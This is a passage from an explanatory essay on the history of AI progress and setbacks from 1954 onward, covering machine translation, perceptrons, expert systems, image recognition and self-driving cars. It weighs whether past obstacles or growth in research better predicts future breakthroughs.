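# Past AI advances and the obstacles that followed them, and whether growth in research predicts faster breakthroughs

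## The two arguments and the terms they depend on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a text or proving a theorem. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers have several times built a system that astonished observers, then found that the same methods failed at something that had seemed achievable soon. Some forecasters expect today's progress to stall as earlier progress did. Others expect breakthroughs to arrive faster than before because much more research now goes into producing them.

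In this dispute, a breakthrough is an advance that lets systems do a class of tasks they could not do before. An obstacle is a problem that a working system exposes and that more of the same work does not at first solve.

### How present-day systems work

Most of today's prominent AI systems are built with machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Earlier researchers mostly wrote the rules by hand, an approach called symbolic AI. The dominant kind of machine-learning program is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine what the network produces for a given input. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.

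Training is the process that sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes it as a long series of corrections in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. A large language model is a model trained this way on a very large body of text. Its basic task is to predict what comes next in a passage, and with further training it can answer questions, translate or write computer code.

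Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train and run a model. Training can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running a model takes more compute if it works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can add compute without hiring more researchers, so an advance credited to "more research" may be partly due to more compute.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. It is saturated when the leading systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

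### The argument from past obstacles

The pessimistic inference is nearly as old as the field. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosopher's review that the RAND Corporation issued, claimed to see a recurrent pattern in AI: "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Each past success in AI exposed an obstacle that its builders had not foreseen.
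2. Present successes resemble the past ones in this respect, so they will expose obstacles too.
3. Obstacles of this kind last for years or decades.
4. Therefore the next breakthroughs will come later than people expect.

The conclusion depends on Premise 3, which is easy to leave unsaid. Suppose every success exposes a new obstacle, but researchers clear each one within four months. The pattern Dreyfus described would hold without exception, and AI would still advance very quickly. Even a long list of obstacles is therefore weak support for the conclusion unless it includes how long each one lasted. "Later than people expect" also needs to refer to a specific forecast. Someone whose forecast already allows ten years for unforeseen trouble has no reason to add another ten because of Dreyfus's argument.

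Dreyfus did see that the duration mattered. He asked whether AI was like an object nearing the speed of light, for which each further gain is harder, or like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. Both options describe lasting obstacles, and he left out the possibility that a few years of ordinary work would clear the difficulty. He based his case for a lasting obstacle on a theory of human thought. According to this theory, people notice things at the edge of awareness, tell essential features from incidental ones and tolerate ambiguity. He held that programs for digital computers leave all of this out, and therefore that two of his four types of intelligent activity had to await a different sort of computer. The theory is separate from the historical pattern, so a reader who rejects it has only the pattern to support the claim that the obstacle is lasting.

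Later versions rely on other explanations. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) attributed the cycle of optimism and disappointment partly to our poor understanding of intelligence, and judged that the cycle "is likely to continue". One error she discussed is the first-step fallacy, a name Dreyfus took from the machine-translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. This is the mistake of treating any success on a narrow task as a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. It explains well why people predict advances too early, but is much less useful for estimating how long a particular obstacle will last.

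Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, went further and claimed that success has been followed by philosophical critique and unexpected difficulty roughly every 30 years since 1958. Three cycles are little evidence of regularity. The dates also match the debate more closely than they match technical progress, and even that match is loose, because Chauvet lists Dreyfus's 1965 critique under 1958.

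The current version of the argument is about large language models. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued in an April 2026 talk that these models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence will require a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His claim is about method, and predicting a date from it requires a further claim about how long the new approach will take to find.

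Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argued against this added step. He granted for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs an advance as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and asked how long such an advance should take. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. In the rule's simplest form, a wait that has already lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Nine years have passed since 2017, so the chance of waiting at least nine more is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting at least three more is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that the advance comes within three years. Alexander added that if language models stopped improving, laboratories would spend only "a few months of confusion" trying the alternatives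 they already had.

The calculation is useful because it replaces "far off" with numbers that people can dispute, but those numbers are uncertain. Alexander lists no landmarks in the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why the next wait should not be similar. The "few months" is a guess about how companies would behave. Alexander expects even less delay than the rule implies because, he argues, the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace.

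### The argument from growing research

That reason is an argument in its own right:

1. Research output in AI is growing exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time.
2. Breakthroughs rise in proportion to research output.
3. Therefore breakthroughs will come sooner than past intervals suggest.

Many authors start from premise 1. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) opens by describing the exponential growth of AI publications as a problem for researchers trying to keep up. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) describes the same kind of growth in papers accepted by five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025.

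The argument's first problem is premise 2, which assumes constant returns, meaning that the thousandth researcher or the millionth paper must add as much progress as the first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) note that many economic models treat long-run growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. The effect of adding researchers therefore depends on how productivity changes at the same time, and Bloom and colleagues argue that it falls.

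A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a field with 1,000 researchers produces one breakthrough every eight years, and its workforce then doubles twice.

| Each time the workforce doubles, productivity | Years between breakthroughs with 1,000 researchers | With 2,000 | With 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| falls by a quarter | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| falls by half | 8 | 8 | 8 |

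In the top row, returns are constant and the field gets the full speed-up. In the middle row, productivity falls, but research grows faster than productivity shrinks, so a weaker version of the argument still holds. In the bottom row, the field has to keep doubling just to maintain its previous pace.

Alexander's reply to the worry about diminishing returns belongs in the bottom row. He writes that fields gain researchers over time and that this usually keeps the interval between advances about constant. But if it takes a growing workforce to keep the interval constant, each researcher is achieving less. His forecast of faster progress therefore depends on AI's workforce growing faster than the rate that used to keep the interval steady. He thinks it is growing that fast, and he expects AI systems to add to the effort.

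A second difficulty is deciding what to count. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) includes publications among its measures of progress, along with patents and benchmark results, and treats researchers and computing resources as inputs. The growth argument often treats publications as an input instead. An argument that counts papers as effort in its premise and then as progress in its conclusion is circular.

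The number of papers may also be a poor measure of knowledge. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) cautions that publications can surge without a real expansion of what is known, and cites an earlier argument that the space of ideas may grow only with the logarithm of the number of papers. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises linearly, so if that argument is right, papers could keep doubling every few years while new ideas arrived at a constant rate.

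*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reasons about research effort directly instead of counting papers. It argues that human research effort grows slowly while the cognitive work done by AI systems grows far faster. Once AI's share rivals the human share, total effort will grow much faster than it does now, and so will technology. This approach treats inputs more cleanly than paper counts do, but it still needs the step from effort to progress, which depends on the returns to research effort.

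The obstacle argument and the growth argument are partly compatible. Successes could keep exposing new obstacles indefinitely while a growing workforce cleared each one in half the time of the last. Choosing between the two conclusions requires knowing how long obstacles last and how much progress a given amount of research produces.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

A bad period in AI can include any of four things: a funding decline, a technical obstacle, a missed prediction, or a slowdown in measured progress. Each can happen without the others, but histories of AI often present a bad period as a single event. In Mitchell's summary of the cycle, progress stalls, and then enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up together. Writers usually call the result an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, and commonly date these winters to 1974–1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s.

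Sponsors can withdraw money for reasons that have little to do with results. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, gives the example of a 1973 law that barred the Pentagon's research agency, a main funder of AI, from funding work without a direct military use. The US Congress passed it out of worry about military influence over universities. If progress slowed because funding fell, that even supports the growth argument, since it means progress depends on how much research people do.

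A prediction can fail while the field does well. Several carmakers predicted that self-driving cars would arrive in 2020, and Mitchell wrote in 2021 that none of the predictions she had collected for 2020 had come true. In the same paper, she described considerable optimism about new deep-learning methods. Dreyfus said he measured failure only against the expectations of people in the field, so missing them does not by itself show that the work had slowed.

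The hype cycle, a model that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995, makes the same separation. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) explains that the cycle's peak and trough come from merging two curves, one for expectations of a technology and one for its maturity. Expectations can fall sharply while the technology continues to mature.

Technical obstacles can exist even while scores are rising. Mitchell describes image and language systems that learn shortcuts and then fail in unfamiliar situations. These shortcuts are correlations in the training data that yield right answers for the wrong reasons. She also lists language benchmarks on which the best of these systems had already passed the measured human score. Scores can flatten without any technical obstacle, because a benchmark is saturated and leaves no room to improve.

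The obstacle argument depends on evidence of technical obstacles, including when they appeared and when they were overcome. Evidence of the other three is relevant only if someone can connect it to a technical obstacle.

### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the two arguments. Case histories can show what stopped a line of work and for how long. Records of benchmarks and deployed systems date the progress made since 2012. Dated predictions by individuals show which way experts have tended to err, and surveys of AI researchers do the same for larger groups. Forecasting tournaments add explicit probabilities, which anyone can score after the deadline. Measurements of research output and its returns test the weak point of the growth argument, the step from more research to more progress.

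## Case histories from 1954 to 1993

To assess the obstacle argument, we need to know how long obstacles delayed progress, and the early history of AI provides some examples. Machine translation, the perceptron, search programs and expert systems each began with a success that impressed outsiders, then ran into a difficulty that the builders had underestimated, and lost money or attention. Documents from the time record what the builders had shown and what they expected next, but the length of each delay has to be worked out from later events.

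### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front pages. Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the experiment was very small. The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, with word stems and endings counted separately. Most of the sixty or so sentences described processes in organic chemistry.

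Each word carried codes that determined which rules the machine applied. The rules swapped the order of words, chose between meanings, dropped words that English does not need and added words that it does (Chemical & Engineering News, 1954). Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, estimated that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules. He forecast that machines could be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

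He extrapolated his estimate from sentences that his own team had picked. Plumb wrote in the *New York Times* article *Russian Is Turned into English by a Fast Electronic Translator* that there were no foreseeable limits to the number of words the device could store. But a bigger dictionary also has more meanings per word. If ten words in a sentence have three senses each, the sentence has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of senses, and usually only one is right.

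Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, gave the standard example in 1960: "The box was in the pen." A reader who knows that a child has been looking for a toy box takes "pen" to mean a playpen. The reader is relying on the fact that toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens, which is not in a grammar or a dictionary.

By the mid-1960s the problem was clear in machine translations. ALPAC (1966), a committee that three US government agencies had set up to review the field, published four systems' translations of a Russian article about space biology. One system listed every possible meaning for the reader to choose from, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow", because the Russian word *luk* means both. Another translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a third translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".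 ALPAC noted that the 1954 samples were more readable than these because the early text was simple or specially selected.

The committee also cited a reading test on physics documents, in which people who used raw machine output worked 21 per cent more slowly than people who used a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Human editors could correct the output, but machine translation with editing cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words at the US Air Force's translation unit, while outside contractors charged $33. By then the government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. ALPAC concluded that no useful machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect".

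Part of the case against further spending was economic. ALPAC found more translators than work for them, and said it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need. It also wanted scientific study of language by computer to continue. Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher who had written in 1964 that the field had hit a "semantic barrier", told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day, but that nobody could say how soon.

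Most sponsors withdrew from machine translation. Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation did not return to the subject until 1985.

A different method eventually got past the ambiguity problem. Around 1990, IBM researchers began to estimate translations from large collections of text that people had already translated. The words around "pen" in millions of real sentences then provided evidence about its meaning that nobody had managed to write down as rules. Google launched a public statistical translation service in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. These methods needed far more digital text and computing power than existed in 1966, so steadier funding might have brought them only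 a little sooner.

### The perceptron

Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron as a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). The hardware version, the Mark I, filled a room and sorted images with a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The *New York Times* covered the perceptron under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself."

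The perceptron did learn, though by a simpler process than the headline implied. Its output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The learning procedure raises the weights on the active inputs when the unit wrongly stays off, and lowers them when it wrongly switches on. Mathematicians proved in the early 1960s that if any setting of the weights gives the right answers, this procedure will find one.

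In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined tasks for which no suitable setting exists. The smallest is "exclusive or", usually written XOR, in which the output must be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, their weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold θ. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Required output | Condition |
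|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | off | 0 ≤ θ |
| (1, 0) | on | w₁ > θ |
| (0, 1) | on | w₂ > θ |
| (1, 1) | off | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two "on" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Under the condition for (0, 0), θ ≥ 0, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. But the condition for (1, 1) is w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so no weights and threshold can satisfy all four conditions, however long the machine trains. On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, with the two "on" cases at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

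Minsky and Papert showed that the problem, which would hardly matter if it were limited to two inputs, grows with the size of the image. For example, to decide whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd, a perceptron needs at least one single unit connected to all the points. Adding more units that each see only part of the picture does not help.

A network with an additional layer can compute XOR. One intermediate unit switches on when at least one input is on, another switches on only when both are, and the output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off. The lasting obstacle was therefore training. When a network with intermediate units gives a wrong answer, it is impossible to tell from the error alone which of those units was at fault. If the units jump straight from off to on, it is also unclear whether a small change in a weight would have improved the result.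 Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, called the training of multilayer networks the field's "reverse salient", a term for the part of an advancing front that has fallen behind.

Back-propagation solved the training problem in principle. It replaces the sudden jump with a smooth curve, then uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. Each weight then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Paul Werbos described the idea for neural networks in 1974, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. A solution therefore existed five years after *Perceptrons*, but it came into wide use only after seventeen, and most of that delay came from lack of attention.

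Funding affected how much attention the idea got. In *One AI or Many?*, published on The Daily Papert, Papert retells the episode as a fairy tale in which an "artificial sister" wants the Pentagon's research funds to herself and sends him and Minsky to kill her "natural" sister. The tale is ironic, so it is weak evidence of anyone's motives, but Papert, who wrote the book with Minsky, treated the rivalry for funds as central. According to Aalto University's course text *Milestones and AI Cycles*, the book dampened enthusiasm and funding for over a decade.

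Better funding probably would not have produced useful networks in the 1970s. One commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online essay, argues that the hardware would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. This is only an informed reader's estimate, but it fits what happened after 1986. According to Aalto University, networks trained by back-propagation lacked computing power, got stuck in poor solutions and often did worse than simpler statistical methods. Back-propagation had removed one obstacle but exposed another, and deep networks took about 25 more years to become the leading method for recognising images.

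### Search programs and toy worlds

Much early AI research treated thinking as search. A program listed the possible actions, then the actions possible after each of those, and looked for a path to its goal. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Two turns, one by each player, give 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines of play. Ten turns, five by each player, give 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a million lines a second would need 87 years to check them all. A machine a thousand times faster could not search even two turns further in the same time. Researchers call this rapid growth in the number of possibilities the combinatorial explosion.

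Programmers slowed this growth by making their programs search fewer lines. Once a program has found one strong reply to a bad move, it can skip the other replies. If it always looks at the best moves first, this cuts the ten-turn search to about 105 million lines. The number of lines still grows exponentially, but the program can look roughly twice as far ahead. In 1967 a chess program at MIT became the first to beat a person in a tournament game.

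Another way to limit the explosion was to restrict a program to a small, simple world. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, the subject of his 1971 thesis at MIT, conversed in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It resolved pronouns, asked about ambiguous requests and explained its actions. The published dialogue was famous for decades. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even in its blocks world, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

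Toy worlds also hid the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a program that represents its world as logical statements has to move a red block. A rule can state that the block's position changes, but the program cannot conclude from this rule that the block is still red or that the green block has stayed where it was. Each of these facts needs a separate statement. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer could need close to 100,000 statements about things that do not happen. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a way to write one rule per fact that lists everything that can change it, which reduces the total to about 1,000. The method works if the programmer can list every cause, which is feasible for a table of blocks but much less so for a kitchen.

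The most influential attack on this work came from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view. His survey opens the collection *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). After two months of reading and interviews, he divided the field into automation, computer models of the brain and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in automation and brain models, and almost none in the bridge. He found that programs succeeded only when their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem, and he identified the combinatorial explosion as the general cause of failure. SHRDLU did not change his mind, because a large computer was barely enough for it to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks.

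Researchers' first objection was to the classification. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose reply appears in the same collection, renamed the bridge "basic research" and argued that it had its own aim of finding the general principles of intelligent behaviour. McCarthy made a similar complaint in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He added that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it.

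That is a fair correction to Lighthill's history, but it does not vindicate the general-purpose programs, because people can know about an obstacle for twenty years and still underestimate it. McCarthy conceded that some colleagues had been briefly over-optimistic. His sharper criticism was that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without identifying the mechanism responsible. Without knowing the mechanism, readers could not tell how far a success would extend, which explains how able people could see SHRDLU and expect general conversation to follow.

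McCarthy was also wrong about what chess programs needed. He expected master-level play to require programs that could represent "chess ideas", and thought that better tree search would not be enough. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining millions of positions a second and scoring them with a hand-designed formula. The obstacle was overcome largely through faster hardware. Open-ended conversation was not solved in the same way, and remained out of reach until the large language models of the 2020s.

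Lighthill also noted in his report that programs could play chess like a county club player, but robots could hardly tell simple objects apart, and engineers struggled to match even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed more generally that tasks adults find intellectually demanding are often easier to automate than the perception and movement of a small child, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. If he was right, the effort a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for machines, and a program's victory at chess is little evidence of how near household robots are.

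In Britain the report caused a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview printed with it, and the next major programme followed a review in 1982. The motive for the report was partly local. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* recounts that the Science Research Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The same article found no general shrinkage in the United States, where membership of the main special-interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, during the supposed winter. Membership measures interest rather than results, and many of the new members worked far from the large laboratories that the funding changes had hit, but the increase rules out a field-wide collapse.

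### Expert systems

The next wave of programs, called expert systems, applied Lighthill's point about narrow knowledge and were sold commercially. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program called an inference engine applies them. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, had several hundred rules. One was roughly that if the bacterium takes a certain stain, is round and grows in chains, then it is probably a streptococcus, with a strength of 0.7. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible diagnosis, looking for rules that would support it, then checking their conditions against laboratory results or asking the doctor.

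When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined the strengths as a + b(1 − a). Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82, because the second rule removed 40 per cent of the doubt left by the first. Aalto University reports that MYCIN often matched or exceeded specialists in controlled evaluations, but hospitals never adopted it for routine care.

XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker DEC, worked forwards from a customer's order, applying whichever rules fitted until it had a complete list of parts and their layout. The first release contained 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, a figure that promoters of expert systems widely repeated.

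Start-ups multiplied, and governments started programmes of their own. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for logical reasoning and natural-language interfaces. American researchers presented it as an economic threat. The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

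Two technical problems limited what the rules could do. They were brittle, meaning that performance collapsed in situations their writers had not foreseen. The researcher Douglas Lenat gave the example of a skin-disease program that would diagnose measles when told about a rusty car. Acquiring the knowledge for the rules also took a lot of work. Engineers had to interview specialists, draft rules, run test cases and trace each mistake back to a faulty rule, and specialists often could not say how they reached their judgements.

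Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. A set of 480 rules contains 114,960 pairs, and doubling the rules roughly quadruples the pairs. Most pairs never interact, but whenever a product changes, someone has to find the ones that do. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, according to Communications of the ACM, and few other companies could afford that.

Lenat tried to fix brittleness by writing down the missing common sense. He expected his project, Cyc, to need about 2,000 person-years to record an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge. It has since accumulated 30 million rules but has not achieved his original vision, partly because its builders could not keep so much knowledge consistent.

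The market for specialized AI hardware collapsed before anyone had solved either problem. MIT researchers had founded two companies that sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. By 1987, general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and demand for the specialized machines fell sharply. This would have happened even if expert systems had worked perfectly. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. Disappointing results and general budget cuts under President Reagan both contributed to the retreat from Strategic Computing.

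HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019) lists Japanese budget cuts among the events of this winter. The Fifth Generation project nevertheless ran for its planned ten years, and its successor programme wound down soon afterwards. The project's parallel machines worked, but few customers wanted them because ordinary processors had improved so quickly.

Some insiders had seen the trouble coming. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, the Japanese government withdrew, every start-up closed and nobody could get money for AI. People were already calling this prospect the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, and it came about much as he had described.

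An article in Communications of the ACM usefully compares expert systems with relational databases, which went from disputed idea to university prototype to start-up at about the same time. Database companies flourished, and their customers could use the product without employing a team to keep adding knowledge to it, so excessive hype alone cannot explain why expert systems failed. The article estimates that the winter lasted two decades, based mainly on how much rarer the phrase "artificial intelligence" became in English-language books. But neural network researchers often called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition during those years, AI funding in South Korea rose, and the winters do not stand out in long-run counts of research output.

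Learning from data removed much of the problem of acquiring knowledge. By about 2000, programs that learned from labelled examples could filter spam and recommend products without hand-written rules. The general knowledge that Lenat wanted to enter by hand took longer to acquire, and large language models later learned much of it from text.

### A speech program that met its target

Another project from the same period lost its funding after a technical success. In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency started a five-year programme on speech understanding. Its written target was a system that could handle connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. A year later, Lighthill wrote that the large sums already spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted".

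In 1976 Carnegie Mellon's HARPY reached the target with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5 per cent. It combined its vocabulary, pronunciations and permitted sentences into one large network of possible paths. As the speech came in, it limited the combinatorial explosion by keeping only the paths that scored close to the best so far. The target was narrower than ordinary speech, and HARPY accepted only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar. It also ran far slower than people talk. These limits were good reasons for more work, but the agency declined to fund the follow-on programme that researchers wanted.

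DARPA cut funding for speech recognition in 1976, the same year the research produced its best result, so budget cuts are not a reliable way to date technical failures. Later speech recognisers kept HARPY's method of pruning paths. When DARPA funded speech research again under Strategic Computing, that work progressed well, while much of the rest of the programme disappointed.

### How long the obstacles lasted

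Where the history allows, the table gives two end dates for each obstacle. The first is when a method first clearly overcame it, and the second is when that method was widely used on ordinary tasks. SHRDLU and chess have separate rows because their obstacles ended very differently.

| Case | Early success | Obstacle on record | First method past it | Wide use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
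| Machine translation | 1954 | Word senses, 1964 | Statistical translation, 1990 | Neural translation, 2016 | 26 to 52 |
| Perceptron | 1958 | Training several layers, 1969 | Back-propagation, 1986 | Deep networks for images, 2012 | 17 to 43 |
| Chess search | 1967 | Combinatorial explosion, 1973 | Deep Blue, 1997 | – | 24 |
| Toy-world conversation | 1971 | Combinatorial explosion, 1973 | Large language models, 2020 | Public chatbots, 2022 | 47 to 49 |
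| Expert systems | 1980 | Cost of rules, 1989 | Learning from examples, about 2000 | Large language models, 2022 | 11 to 33 |

These lags support the claim that obstacles can last for decades, though choosing the dates involves judgement. If Werbos's work in 1974 counts as overcoming the perceptron's limits, the perceptron lag is five years. If the combinatorial explosion is dated from the start of the field, as McCarthy's account implies, the chess lag roughly doubles.

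Selection is a bigger problem than dating. Histories of AI retell these cases because the difficulties lasted. A difficulty solved in eighteen months does not lead to a government inquiry, and few people remember it. Lighthill briefly mentions one such difficulty, the recognition of printed characters, which had proved surprisingly hard but was progressing well by 1972. Nobody counts it among the great disappointments of AI. An average of the famous cases will therefore overstate how long a typical obstacle lasts, and four or five cases are too few for a reliable average anyway.

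The lags reflect neglect as well as difficulty. The National Science Foundation ignored machine translation for nearly two decades, and few people worked on multilayer networks in the 1970s. A lag measured in calendar years includes such periods in full, even when little research took place. A field with ten times as many researchers might have found back-propagation sooner, but it would still have lacked the computers to make good use of it.

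A fairer test would take a list of difficulties drawn up at one date and follow all of them. Lighthill's survey allows a rough version. In 1972 he described ordinary speech, handwriting, chess above amateur level, general translation and general problem-solving as disappointing or out of reach, and he looked 25 years ahead. By 1997 Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, American banks were using machines to read handwritten amounts on cheques, and shops sold software that took dictation at normal speaking speed. General translation and general problem-solving were still unsolved. Three of the five problems were therefore solved within 25 years, if narrow commercial products count as success. Even this sample leans towards harder problems, because Lighthill was listing disappointments.

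## Benchmarks and deployed systems since 2012

After 2012, researchers had striking successes in image recognition, self-driving cars and language models, but in each field they then met a difficulty they had overlooked or underestimated. Some of these difficulties lasted two or three years, much less than those in the famous early cases. Others are still unsolved, including one that has been on record for more than a decade.

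### Image recognition

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Their network, AlexNet, got all five guesses wrong on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, while the next best entry failed on 26.2 per cent. By 2015 a Microsoft network failed on 3.6 per cent, while a trained person failed on roughly 5 per cent.

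An obstacle came to light in December 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misidentify a photograph. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. In a well-known one that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a year later, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after the researchers altered the pixels very slightly.

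Goodfellow's explanation was that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image by a weight, then adds the results, and the weights average 0.01 in size. Someone who knows the weights can raise the total by about 7.5 (150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005) by shifting each number up or down by 0.005 to match the sign of its weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes to fool it.

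The main defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. On a standard set of small images, the best networks classified about 45 per cent correctly under attack in 2017 and about 74 per cent in 2024. People manage about 90 per cent. This progress has been slow given how many people have worked on the problem.

Image networks also relied on the shortcuts that Mitchell describes. In 2018 Sara Beery and colleagues showed that networks which recognised cows in fields could miss a cow on a beach. A year later, researchers built a test called ObjectNet from photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, and networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Broader training data helped a great deal. In 2021 OpenAI compared a conventional network with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned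 images. Both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet the conventional network scored 32.6 per cent and CLIP 72.3 per cent.

### Self-driving cars

In October 2015 a Google self-driving car took a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else on board. The remaining difficulty was the huge variety of rare situations. A typical American driver would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 75 years, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it twice a week.

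In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and had restarted its prediction of her path each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Because road deaths are rare, it also takes a long time to prove that a self-driving car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the human rate, this falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, or 275 million miles. A company's cars would need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at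 least as safe as human drivers.

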